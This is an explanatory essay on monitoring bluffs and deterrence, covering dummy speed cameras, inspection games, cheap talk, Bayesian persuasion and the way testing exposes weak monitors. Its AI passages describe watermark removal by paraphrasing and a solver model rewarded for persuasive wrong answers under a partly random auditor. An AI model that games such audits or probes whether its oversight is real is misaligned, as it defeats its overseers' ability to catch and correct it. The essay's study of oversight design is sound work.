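# When bluffed monitoring deters misbehavior and when it collapses

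## What a monitoring bluff is and how deterrence works

In 2011 the police in the English county of Northamptonshire switched off their fixed speed cameras but left the housings standing to deter speeding, according to the BBC's *Half of UK road speed cameras are switched off*. Retired housings, which cannot catch speeding drivers, still stood around the county in 2025, when Northamptonshire Police told a member of the public that the force ran only mobile cameras and eight cameras on the M1 motorway.

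A monitoring bluff is an exaggerated claim about one's ability to detect misconduct, made or left uncorrected so that people behave as if it were true. The claim need not be in words. Putting up a camera housing with no camera inside is one example. Anyone with too few inspectors to enforce a rule has a reason to bluff, whether a police force, a tax office, an employer or a company that sells access to an AI system.

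The claimed detection rate is the share of violations that the monitor says it catches. The true detection rate is the share it does catch. The perceived detection rate is the share that a would-be violator believes the monitor catches, and this is the rate that governs behavior. A bluff works as long as the perceived rate stays well above the true rate. Exposure is the event or process by which people learn how far the true rate falls short of the claimed rate.

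### Five forms of bluff

Bluffs differ in what they overstate:

- A device that does not work. The housing contains no live camera, so its true detection rate is zero whatever drivers believe.
- Inflated accuracy. The tool runs, but it misses more than its owner admits. A university might announce that its software catches 95% of AI-written essays when the software catches 40%.
- Inflated coverage. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor observes at all, as distinct from its accuracy on what it observes. An employer who claims to read all staff email, and in fact samples one message in a thousand, overstates coverage even if the reviewers never misjudge a message they read.
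- Deliberate vagueness. The monitor gives few details and lets the audience fill the gap with a generous guess.
- Real detection without follow-through. The monitor catches violations as often as it claims to, and then does nothing: no fine, no ban, no report to the police.

The last form stretches the definition a little, since the detection is real, but it belongs here because the violator fears a penalty that would never come, just like the driver in front of the dead camera. The forms can also combine. Staffordshire's police had 272 fixed cameras, of which 14 were active, so each dead camera was a device bluff and the network as a whole was a coverage bluff.

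Vagueness is the hardest form to classify, because monitors often have good reasons to keep quiet. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that some measures against the misuse of AI work best when their details, and sometimes even their existence, are secret, because people who know the detection procedure can evade it more easily. Its examples are speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know the locations, and tax authorities, which rarely explain how they find fraud. The argument seems right about catching people but is weaker about deterring them, since a monitor that nobody has heard of cannot discourage anybody. A monitor can also keep its method secret while being completely honest about its detection rate. Secrecy becomes a bluff when the monitor knows that people infer much better detection than exists, and relies on that inference.

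A false claim about monitoring is a bluff only if whoever makes it knows it is false. A school that buys a worthless detector and believes the sales brochure is making an honest mistake when it tells students the detector works. The students may behave the same way whether the school is mistaken or bluffing. If the school later learns that the detector fails but keeps the warning on the wall, it is bluffing.

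Open random checks are not bluffs either. A tax office that announces it will audit one return in fifty, and does so, is telling the truth, even though no taxpayer knows who will be audited. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, described a road with warning signs at several possible camera sites and a single automatic camera that the authorities regularly moved, so drivers did not know which site had the camera. The same newspaper reported a plan for 5,000 roadside shells, of which one in a hundred would hold working equipment, or about 50 cameras for the whole country. That plan is a coverage bluff for drivers who believe every shell is live, but a random check with published odds for those who have read the figure.

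### Why certainty carries most weight

Deterrence is the prevention of wrongdoing through fear of punishment. The philosophers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham founded the theory in the eighteenth century, and its three basic terms have hardly changed since. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a sanction given that someone commits the offense, severity as how much the sanction hurts, and celerity as how soon it follows. He also distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of the threat on people who might offend, from specific deterrence, the effect of an actual punishment on the person who received it. Bluffs work through general deterrence, because a monitor that catches no one cannot punish anyone.

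Deterrence also comes in degrees. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (Guan and Lo, 2021), a review of 34 studies, starts from a distinction by the criminologist Jack Gibbs. Under absolute deterrence, a person refrains from an offense entirely, at least in part because of the risk of punishment. Under restrictive deterrence, the offender continues but cuts back to lower that risk. Later work expanded restrictive deterrence to include offending more carefully. Drug dealers in the studies used an elaborate handshake to hide the exchange, worked from home, or sold cannabis instead of heroin because the penalty was lighter. *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) adds offending for shorter periods and moving to other times and places. A bluffer gains from fewer offenses, but an offender who has learned to hide from an imaginary monitor will also be harder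 for a real one to catch.

Certainty gets the most weight of the three basic terms. Nagin's 2013 review of the field reached officials through *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice. The summary's first point is that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin says the evidence supports a deterrent effect from the certainty of apprehension, which is a narrower claim than the old principle that certain punishment deters.

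The case rests on studies of harsher penalties and studies of changes in policing. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, exposed felons who committed gun crimes to much longer federal sentences, and researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell at age 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction, but the law's cost probably far exceeded its benefit. In the policing studies, a randomized experiment that doubled patrols at crime hot spots cut crime calls by between 6% and 13%. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible patrols, changed less.

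Nagin distinguishes between police as apprehension agents, who catch offenders after the fact, and as sentinels, whose presence stops the offense from happening. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. A sentinel works by being seen, which a dummy can imitate. Arrest counts are therefore a poor measure of deterrence, because they leave out every offense that someone considered and dropped.

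But getting caught must still lead to punishment. In one randomized trial, people with unpaid court fines paid them when they faced a short, near-certain jail term. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin remarks that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. He describes the chance of punishment as a product of probabilities: being caught, being prosecuted if caught, being convicted if prosecuted, and being sanctioned if convicted. If any of these is zero, the chance of punishment is zero, so detection without punishment counts as a form of bluff.

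Later reviewers keep this ranking but expect smaller effects. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, places certainty first, speed second and severity last, but stresses that the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Durlauf and Nagin, who favor moving money from prisons to policing, call their conclusions tentative. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, raise a more basic objection, which is that most studies test certainty, severity or speed alone even though the three always act together. In their book *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* (2025), they add that nobody has systematically answered when legal punishments deter. The certainty principle is therefore a good guide to which aspect of punishment matters most, but increasing certainty may not change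 behavior much.

### The deterrence rule

Beccaria held that the harm a punishment inflicts need only exceed the advantage of the crime, in a passage that the open textbook chapter *Deterrence* quotes. The modern rule adds a discount for the chance of getting away with it. Suppose a violation brings a gain *g*, detection brings a sanction *s*, and the actor believes that the monitor catches a share *p* of violations. The expected penalty is then *p* × *s*, and the violation stops paying when

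*p* × *s* > *g*, or equivalently *p* > *g* / *s*.

The ratio *g* / *s* is the deterrence threshold, the perceived detection rate above which an actor expects to lose by committing a violation. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100, the threshold is 10%. An actor who believes the detection rate is 12% expects a penalty of 12 and is deterred, while one who believes it is 8% expects a penalty of 8 and a net gain of 2.

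This version assumes that violators keep the gain even when the monitor catches them. If they forfeit it, the threshold falls to 10/110, or about 9%. Weak follow-through changes the threshold much more. If only one detection in four leads to the sanction, and the actor knows it, the expected penalty falls to a quarter of its size and the threshold rises to 40%.

If the true detection rate is 2% and the monitor claims 50%, someone who discounts the claim by three quarters still expects a 12.5% chance of detection, which is above the threshold. But at that discount, the bluff changes the behavior only of people whose thresholds lie between 2% and 12.5%. With the same sanction, a person who stands to gain 1 has a threshold of 1%, so the true rate would have deterred them. A person who stands to gain 30 has a threshold of 30% and misbehaves anyway.

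On paper the rule treats certainty and severity alike, since doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Why, then, does certainty do better in the field? Part of Nagin's explanation is that arrest itself is costly, through the censure of family and friends and the loss of standing or work, whatever the court does later. Say that these informal costs make up 80 of the 100 in the example and the legal penalty only 20. Doubling the legal penalty raises the total to 120, a gain of a fifth. Doubling the detection rate doubles everything. (The 80/20 split is invented, but the point holds whenever informal costs are large.)

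The 10% figure is also an illustration, not an estimate. Tyler cites a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a perceived risk below roughly 30% has little or no effect on behavior. That number describes where risk starts to affect people's behavior in general, whereas the threshold in the rule differs from actor to actor. If Paternoster is right, a bluff has to raise the perceived rate further than the arithmetic alone requires.

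Because *p* is a belief, the rule allows for deterrence without actual detection. Geerken and Gove (1975), in *Deterrence*, treated deterrence as a system of communication that tries to convince potential offenders that detection is likely, that punishment will follow and that it will outweigh the gain. They argued that the actual chance of punishment would be irrelevant if the authorities controlled all information about what happens to offenders. Their example of such a closed society was a small-group laboratory. In an open society, the message and the facts usually correspond at least to some extent, partly because people who offend and get away with it learn from the experience. Tyler argues that ordinary law enforcement also relies heavily on the public's tendency to overestimate the risk. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people know the legal penalties only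 imperfectly but do respond to changes in enforcement, especially of conduct that concerns them personally.

### Bentham's panopticon

Bentham's panopticon, a prison design he published in 1791, comes close to Geerken and Gove's closed society. It was a circular building with cells around the rim and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Light from the outer windows made each prisoner visible from the lodge, while blinds and partitions hid the inspector. One inspector could not watch every cell at once, but no prisoner could tell when the inspector was looking, so each had reason to behave as if always watched. The design is a system of random checks if the inspector looks into cells at unpredictable moments, but it is a bluff if the lodge is empty, and the prisoners cannot directly see which is the case.

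### Three kinds of AI oversight

Misuse detection is an AI provider's screening of accounts, prompts and outputs for forbidden uses. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford describes how this usually worked at the time of GPT-4. Automated classifiers checked what users typed and what the model returned. The provider flagged users who kept triggering the filters, then warned them, limited their access or banned them. Misuse detection is meant to deter customers with harmful aims, such as fraudsters and malware writers. It does not cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines, where nobody can reliably oversee what they do.

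A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognize AI-generated content. To watermark text, the developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector can pick it up in a long passage. Anderljung and Hazell warned in 2023 that a second AI system might remove the signal by paraphrasing the text. Watermarks are aimed at people who would pass off generated material as human writing or real photographs, such as propagandists, cheating students and makers of fake images.

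Compute tracking covers methods for learning where AI chips are, who uses computing power, how much they use and what they use it for. The early tools that Anderljung and Hazell describe are customer checks by cloud companies and chip sellers, and the October 2022 US export controls on AI chips bound for China. The targets are smugglers, companies and governments that want computing power for purposes the rules forbid. They may stand to gain a great deal, and a larger gain raises the threshold for deterring them, so a bluff that would deter a casual fraudster might not deter a government.

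## What formal models say about unverified claims

The deterrence rule covers only the would-be violator's incentives and treats the detection rate as fixed. But detection costs money, and the people who pay for it respond to incentives too. Game theorists analyze both sides' choices in the inspection game, the standard model of the contest between law enforcers and potential offenders.

### The inspection game

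*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a game between one citizen and one inspector, who choose at the same time. The citizen either violates a rule or complies, and the inspector either inspects or does not. An inspection always uncovers a violation if there is one. The gain *g* and the sanction *s* are the same as in the deterrence rule. The inspector loses *k* for each inspection and receives a reward *r* for each violation caught.

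| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen violates | citizen *g* − *s*, inspector *r* − *k* | citizen *g*, inspector 0 |
| Citizen complies | citizen 0, inspector −*k* | citizen 0, inspector 0 |

When the sanction exceeds the citizen's gain from violating, and the inspector's reward for catching a violation exceeds the cost of inspecting, no fixed pair of choices can last. If the inspector always inspects, the citizen always complies, so inspecting is wasted effort and the inspector stops. The citizen then starts to violate, which makes inspecting worthwhile again.

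In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The inspector inspects at the rate *g* / *s*, which makes the citizen's expected sanction equal to the gain from violating. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100, the inspector inspects 10% of the time, which is exactly the deterrence threshold. The citizen violates at the rate *k* / *r*, which makes the inspector's expected reward from an inspection equal to its cost. If an inspection costs 1 and a catch earns 20, the citizen violates 5% of the time.

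The violation rate does not depend on the size of the sanction. Doubling the sanction to 200 halves the inspection rate to 5% but leaves the violation rate at 5%, because inspectors check less often once citizens become more cautious. Halving the cost of an inspection does halve the violation rate. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game to expose what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating the chance of getting caught as fixed by nature when another person decides it.

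This paradox is disputed. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations in which citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, and found that high penalties did eliminate crime. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also eliminated it, while those in between worked worst. When inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, the penalty again stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on the initial crime rate. If that rate was below *k* / *r*, the whole population became criminal. There was so little crime to find that inspectors who didn't inspect did better than those who did, and the others copied them. The result is partly an artifact, since in a model of pure copying nobody can revive a practice that has died out, whereas a police chief can order inspections to resume. But it seems realistic that a low crime rate would make inspection look pointless.

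### Why a successful monitor is tempted to stop

Citizens in the inspection game know the inspection rate. If they instead learn about it slowly, an inspector who has been checking 10% of the time can stop, save the cost of inspections, and still get good behavior until citizens notice. The inspector has never said anything false, but is now bluffing by letting citizens believe that the inspections continue.

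Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same temptation in the training of AI models. In their game a "solver" model answers questions and an "auditor" model decides whether to check the answer. They assume that ordinary training gives the solver some extra reward for answers that are persuasive but wrong. In equilibrium, the audit rate equals that extra reward divided by the gap between what the solver earns when it passes an audit and what it earns when it fails. The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards:

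(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 2 for a false alarm. In equilibrium, 75% of answers are then good. If undetected misbehavior earns the solver 2 extra points and getting caught takes away 10, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling that penalty cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. Training doesn't reliably settle at this equilibrium because it is unstable. Good behavior without audits would be the most efficient outcome, but it isn't an equilibrium, because the solver would drift back to misbehaving.

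One proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a test meant to break the program. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards after each round of training. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of 400 tasks, wrong programs made up 57% of responses, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward, but the solver also declined much more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

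Agarwal and colleagues did not test a bluff, and one would have had no effect in their experiment. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely. This kind of solver responds to audits that happen during training, not to claims about them. A bluff can work only on an agent that bases its expectations on something besides its own past rewards and penalties.

An inspector who can make a binding promise avoids this problem. If citizens comply whenever the chance of inspection is above 10%, and the inspector is bound to check 11% of the time, everyone complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term leadership for when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period, while the other side keeps count. If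 the inspector can commit to the same random schedule he would follow in equilibrium, the other side obeys the law as long as any visits remain. The improvement comes entirely from the commitment, since the schedule is unchanged.

However, the promise to inspect at random is hard to keep. If an inspector checks 11% of the time and never catches anybody, the inspections will look wasteful to a budget committee. Random checks need especially strong commitment because someone must carry out each inspection even when it seems pointless. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a related problem in which a principal can inspect what an agent reports. The principal inspects some agents at random under full commitment, but under limited commitment the principal's preferred equilibrium contains no random inspections.

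### Why the claim alone carries no information

A monitor that cannot bind itself can still engage in cheap talk, which means making statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the audience cannot check. Suppose a strong monitor catches 50% of violations, a weak one catches 2%, and both want everyone to comply. If claiming to catch half of all violations deterred people, the weak monitor would make the same claim, so a listener who understands this learns nothing from it. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that when the speaker wants the listener to take the same action whatever the truth is, every equilibrium is uninformative.

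The audience then falls back on what it already believed about monitors in general. If one monitor in five is strong, the average detection rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%. A person with a threshold of 10% complies without hearing any claim, and weak monitors deter this person only because strong ones exist. If only one in ten is strong, the average is 6.8% and the same person violates. No unverified claim can change that decision, and the strong monitor loses most because it would easily deter this person if it could prove its rate.

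Cheap talk conveys more when the two sides want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can credibly report the range in which the truth lies, but not its exact value. In the standard textbook case, all detection rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely and the speaker wants the listener to overestimate the rate by a fixed amount. If that amount is 10 percentage points, the speaker can credibly say "below 30%" or "above 30%" but nothing more precise. A speaker whose true rate is exactly 30% would like the listener to believe 40%. The two messages lead the listener to expect 15% or 65%, which are equally far from 40%, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either. Once the desired exaggeration reaches 25 points, no message is credible.

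*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. A monitor's claims to potential violators are close to the worst case for credibility, because the monitor wants them to believe the monitoring rate is as high as possible. A police force might have more reason to be truthful when briefing a neighboring force that needs a fairly accurate figure to plan its own patrols.

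Unverified comparisons can sometimes be credible. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and does not care which one the buyer takes. The seller can therefore credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a monitor might credibly admit that it detects one kind of fraud better than another, provided that it gains equally from either statement. Wolitzky notes that even this credibility may be fragile, because a small private preference for one message could decide what the speaker says.

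The theory that cheap talk carries no information assumes listeners who know the speaker's motives and reason correctly from them. A bluff can still work on people who take the claim at face value or have never considered that the monitor might be weak. It can also stop people from revising a high opinion they already hold of the monitor. The models therefore predict that bluffs will fail first with audiences who have the most reason to think about the monitor's incentives.

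### What makes a claim believable

A signal is convincing when it costs a weak monitor more than a strong one. An impressive control room, however expensive, costs both the same, so if both value compliance equally, either both will build it or neither will. Suppose instead that a monitor invites outsiders to attempt 100 harmless test violations and pays 1.5 for each one it misses. The strong monitor expects to miss 50 and pay 75, while the weak one expects to miss 98 and pay 147. If deterrence is worth 100 to each, only the strong monitor gains from the offer.

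Outside verification works similarly, but without the payments. If an independent tester plants 20 violations and certifies any monitor that catches at least five, a monitor that detects 50% of violations passes more than 99% of the time, while one that detects 2% passes about once in 26,000 attempts. The planted violations must resemble real ones, and the monitor must not be able to tell which are planted.

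When monitors can prove their monitoring rates, silence is informative too. Economists who study verifiable disclosure assume that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The monitors with the highest rates then have a strong reason to publish them, the next best follow to avoid looking worse than they are, and the public comes to suspect that those who stay quiet have low rates. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum, with costly lies in between. A law that punishes false claims about monitoring would move a monitor away from the cheap-talk end, but only to the extent that enforcement is likely.

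Most monitors rely on visible catches. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains how a conviction can keep deterring later offenses. In the model, a regulator faces a new firm in each period and profits from convictions, which are the only sign of its activity that firms can see. In the plain inspection game, past convictions don't affect later offending. They do when the regulator must pay a start-up cost, such as for hiring specialists or building a laboratory, each time it resumes inspections after a pause. Firms can then infer from a conviction that the regulator has already paid this cost and can continue cheaply.

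Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 1, plus another 3 to start up if it has been idle, and a conviction earns it 20. In a single round, firms offend 20% of the time if they know the regulator has been idle ((1 + 3) / 20) and 5% of the time if they know it has been inspecting (1 / 20). In the repeated game, offending drops after a conviction and climbs back as time passes without another. As a real example, Dilmé and Garrett cite American bread manufacturers, who cut their mark-ups after the Department of Justice prosecuted price fixing.

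A monitor's reputation depends on what it is trying to achieve. When Dilmé and Garrett let the regulator care only about preventing offenses, they found some equilibria in which it never inspects. Firms ignore convictions in these equilibria, so the regulator has no reason to seek one. A monitor can also mislead the public by publicizing its catches. If it catches 2% of violations and publicizes every catch, the public cannot tell ten catches out of 20 from ten out of 500 because it doesn't know how many violations there were.

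### Deterring with partial monitoring and without lies

A monitor with too few inspectors can deter more misbehavior without bluffing. Economists have worked out several ways to do this with the same resources, by choosing whom to watch and what to reveal, while the people being monitored correctly understand their odds of inspection.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to work out whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired behavior difficult. If police secretly place one patrol on one of ten stretches of road, each stretch has a 10% chance of being patrolled. Drivers who slow down when the chance of a patrol is at least 5% will slow down everywhere, so secrecy is best. Drivers who slow down only when the chance is at least 25% will speed everywhere,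 so the police do better by announcing the location, which makes drivers slow down on that stretch. The approach assumes full commitment, meaning that the patrol goes where the police said it would, even though drivers who believed the announcement no longer speed there.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) apply the idea to police crackdowns in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime and half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk and all 50 tempted citizens offend. If they check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and ignore the blue-eyed ones, only the tempted blue-eyed citizens offend, and the crime rate falls from 50% to 25%. This works only if the police commit to the two levels of checking and tell people which group they are in,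 and if people cannot change groups.

Concentrating patrols helps when a little policing achieves almost nothing and more achieves a lot. If each extra patrol deters less than the one before, spreading them evenly is better. Paternoster suggests that people hardly notice risks below roughly 30%, which, if correct, would favor concentration.

Eeckhout and colleagues contrast their model, in which nobody is fooled, with an older theory in criminology that explains crackdowns as a psychological bluff. In that theory, a short show of force makes offenders overestimate the risk after the police have left. Eeckhout and colleagues tested their model on speed controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police announced that they would monitor a section of highway during a six-hour window. On the A14, drivers had roughly a 25% to 30% chance of being monitored during an announced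 control, against 1% or 2% without an announcement. The police set the schedule at least a month ahead and appear to have always followed it, which comes close to the commitment their model requires.

*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) has the model closest to a bluff. Bayesian persuasion means choosing in advance a rule for what to reveal, when the audience knows the rule and draws the correct inference. In the model, a driver will park illegally if the chance of a fine is below 1/3, and an inspector is nearby 1/4 of the time, so with no information the driver always parks illegally. If the city always reveals whether an inspector is nearby, it deters the driver 1/4 of the time.

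The city can do much better with two messages, "high" and "as usual." When an inspector is near, it always sends "high." When none is near, it sends "high" two-thirds of the time and "as usual" otherwise. "High" therefore appears 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4 of the time. An inspector is nearby a third of those times, which is just enough to deter the driver, so deterrence rises from zero to 75% without extra inspectors.

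Most "high" messages appear when no inspector is around, but they are still true because they indicate only a one-in-three risk. To keep them true, the city must sometimes display "as usual," which effectively permits illegal parking, even though it would rather display "high" each time. If it displayed "high" 90% of the time, the risk behind the message would fall to about 28%, and drivers who knew this would ignore it. Hernández and Neeman assume that the city can commit to its rule and that drivers know the rule. They defend the assumption by arguing that a city caught overusing "high" would lose its power to deter future drivers. This defense requires that someone can detect the overuse, for instance by counting how often the message appears.

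### How testing wears down a bluff

Even when people cannot check a claim directly, they can learn from violations. Suppose someone's belief about the detection rate follows a Beta(3,7) distribution. The two numbers work like a record of past cases: it is as if the person had seen ten violations, of which the monitor caught three and missed seven. The mean is 3/10, or 30%. After *n* further violations with *c* catches, the mean becomes

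(3 + *c*) / (10 + *n*).

If the monitor catches nothing, the mean estimate of its detection rate falls below a threshold of 10% after 21 violations, since 3/31 is about 9.7%. A bluffing monitor with a true detection rate of 2% would miss all 21 with probability 0.98²¹, or about 65%, so this test will probably expose it. An honest monitor with a true rate of 30% would miss all 21 with probability 0.7²¹, or about 0.06%, so the test will almost never discredit it.

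Each catch adds ten to the number of violations needed to push the belief below the threshold. A monitor with a 2% detection rate catches one violation in 50 on average, which is far too few to sustain the belief. This person's belief has about an 88% chance of falling below the threshold at least once within 31 violations. A more confident belief lasts longer. Someone who starts from Beta(30,70) also expects a 30% detection rate but needs 201 undetected violations in a row to change their mind, and even a monitor with a 2% rate would miss all 201 less than 2% of the time.

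But the person in this example has no reason to begin testing. They expect to lose 20 from the first violation (a gain of 10 against an expected penalty of 30), and they see only about a 5% chance that the true rate is below their threshold. Finding out would take 21 tests, which isn't worth the expected losses. So they comply and learn nothing about the true rate. If everyone is in this position, the bluff prevents the violations that could expose it, and a monitor that detects nothing has the same empty record as one that detects everything.

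It ends when someone violates for other reasons. A person who stands to gain 40 has a threshold of 40% and violates even while believing the detection rate is 30%. What happens next depends on how many such testers there are and how much they tell others. The table assumes that the monitor detects nothing, that each tester commits one violation a week, and that everyone else starts from Beta(3,7) with a threshold of 10%.

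| Testers | Results that reach the others | Weeks until the others stop believing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never |
| 1 | all | 21 |
| 3 | all | 7 |
| 21 | all | 1 |
| 21 | one in seven | 7 |
| 21 | none | never |

Twenty-one people who test the monitoring and tell no one what they found weaken the bluff less than one person who tells others. Anything that stops violators from sharing what they find protects a weak monitor, such as distrust among them or the wish to keep a profitable gap in the monitoring to oneself.

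When thresholds differ, a bluff can look sound for weeks and then collapse much faster. Suppose there is one talkative tester and four groups of five people, with thresholds of 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. After three weeks of undetected violations, the shared belief is 3/13, or 23%, and the first group joins in. Their violations lower the belief to 16% in the fourth week, and the second group joins. It falls to 10% in the fifth week, and the third group joins. By the end of the sixth week it is below 7% and everyone has stopped complying. The tester alone would have needed 21 weeks to persuade the last group.

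These calculations assume that people are as likely to hear about a catch as a miss. If caught violators can't tell their stories, because they are in prison or banned from the forum, people will hear only from those who got away, which will undermine even an honest monitor. At a true detection rate of 30%, an average of 21 out of 30 violations succeed, and someone who hears only about those will wrongly conclude that violations are worth the risk. An honest monitor therefore has good reason to publish its catches. A bluffing monitor benefits when the public hears only about catches, because each one raises the perceived detection rate and nothing lowers it.

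A threat to punish later also slows violators' learning, because a week of silence could mean either that they escaped or that the monitor is saving up evidence. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) models a person who can learn whether an action benefits them by trying it, and an informed sender who wants to dissuade them. If the sender knows, even imperfectly, whether the person tried the action in the first period, the sender's best strategy involves revealing information in the second. For a monitor with little capacity, this suggests reserving some of it to warn people who have just made their first attempt, because a monitor that saw nothing could not name the violation.

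## What surveys show about how people judge the risk of being caught

The learning example with the Beta distribution assumed a starting belief about the detection rate. Researchers have measured such beliefs by asking people how likely they would be to get caught. The answers are usually far above the true rate and only weakly related to it.

### Beliefs and actual arrest rates

Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, used two American surveys that followed the same young people over several years. In one, about 4,600 boys aged 12 to 16 in 1997 estimated the chance that police would arrest them if they stole a car. Their average estimate was 61%. The actual arrest rate for car theft was about 10%, according to official statistics adjusted for unreported thefts. The boys themselves reported only about five arrests for every 100 thefts of more than $50.

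The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, since a boy who imagined stealing cars repeatedly would reasonably give a higher chance of eventually being caught. The true risk may also be higher for boys who don't steal, because some of them abstain knowing they would be bad at it. But even boys who had stolen a car in the past year put the chance at 45%. If people overestimate the risk this much by default, a weak monitor may not need to claim anything, and publishing its true detection rate might encourage violations.

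People also seem to know little about how enforcement differs from place to place. In a study published in 2005, the criminologist Gary Kleck and three colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone and compared their answers with official punishment rates. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the work, *Gary Kleck*, reports no strong correlation between the two. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, calls the association negligible and says this undermines any study that uses actual punishment levels as a proxy for perceived ones. Lochner found that boys in counties where the arrest rate for car theft was 10 points higher gave answers 1.3 points higher. The difference shrank to 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, once he accounted for age, race and living in a metropolitan area.

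Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, argue that it is premature to advise police on how to deter crime until someone shows that perceived risk follows actual risk. They accuse Nagin and Apel of dismissing the null results on questionable methodological grounds. If people mainly notice enforcement that concerns them, as Apel finds, the null results are less surprising, since a resident who never steals has no reason to know the local arrest rate for theft.

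An experiment with drivers suggests how both sides could be right. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, showed 1,147 American drivers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car speeding on a 70 mph highway. When the car was passing other traffic, drivers put the chance of a ticket at 42% on average if the speedometer showed 76 mph and 56% if it showed 86 mph. Drivers asked to imagine that a new governor was increasing patrols gave an average of 56% for the same scene, compared with 41% for those asked to imagine budget cuts. These drivers were told about enforcement just before they answered, whereas Kleck's respondents had only what they had picked up in ordinary life. The weak link between actual and perceived risk may therefore mean mainly that people don't hear about changes in enforcement.

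People who don't know the true rate can't notice that it is lower than claimed, so their ignorance protects a bluff. But it also means that many claims, true or false, never reach them.

### What British drivers believed about speed cameras

Drivers' beliefs about speed cameras can be compared directly with the facts, since the police know how many housings are empty. Corbett and Simon (1999), in *The effects of speed cameras*, ran 12 surveys of 6,879 British drivers between 1993 and 1996, when the cameras were new. In the Thames Valley, Northumbria and the West Midlands, only one in eight to one in 13 housings held a working camera at any time. In each survey that asked, between 47% and 60% of drivers thought at least half did. National newspapers reported in 1997, after the surveys had ended, that not all housings held working cameras, so later drivers may have given lower estimates.

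Warning signs alone convinced almost as many drivers that they would be caught as real cameras did. In Eastleigh, Hampshire, the authorities put up camera signs on a 30 mph road without installing any cameras. Before the signs went up, 70% of drivers thought they would probably get caught within three months if they regularly exceeded 45 mph there. Two months after the signs appeared, 87% thought so, and the figure had hardly changed four months later. On roads with real cameras, it was between 89% and 95%. The question was about regular speeding, so these figures don't measure the perceived risk of a single trip. The signs were plausible because nearby Southampton already had red-light cameras, and Corbett and Simon suggest that some drivers assumed there were hidden or mobile speed cameras.

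Drivers knew much less about how the cameras worked. In every survey, about a third said they would trigger a camera on a 30 mph road at 35 mph, and about a quarter said 40 mph. The actual trigger speeds differed by up to 10 mph between sites, but this had no visible effect on the answers. Most drivers said they were guessing, and no more than 7% said their answer came from the media. Their expectations about punishment, which is public, were far more accurate. About three quarters expected a speeding ticket for driving at 45 mph, and 77% of the speeding offenses that the authorities dealt with in 1995 resulted in one.

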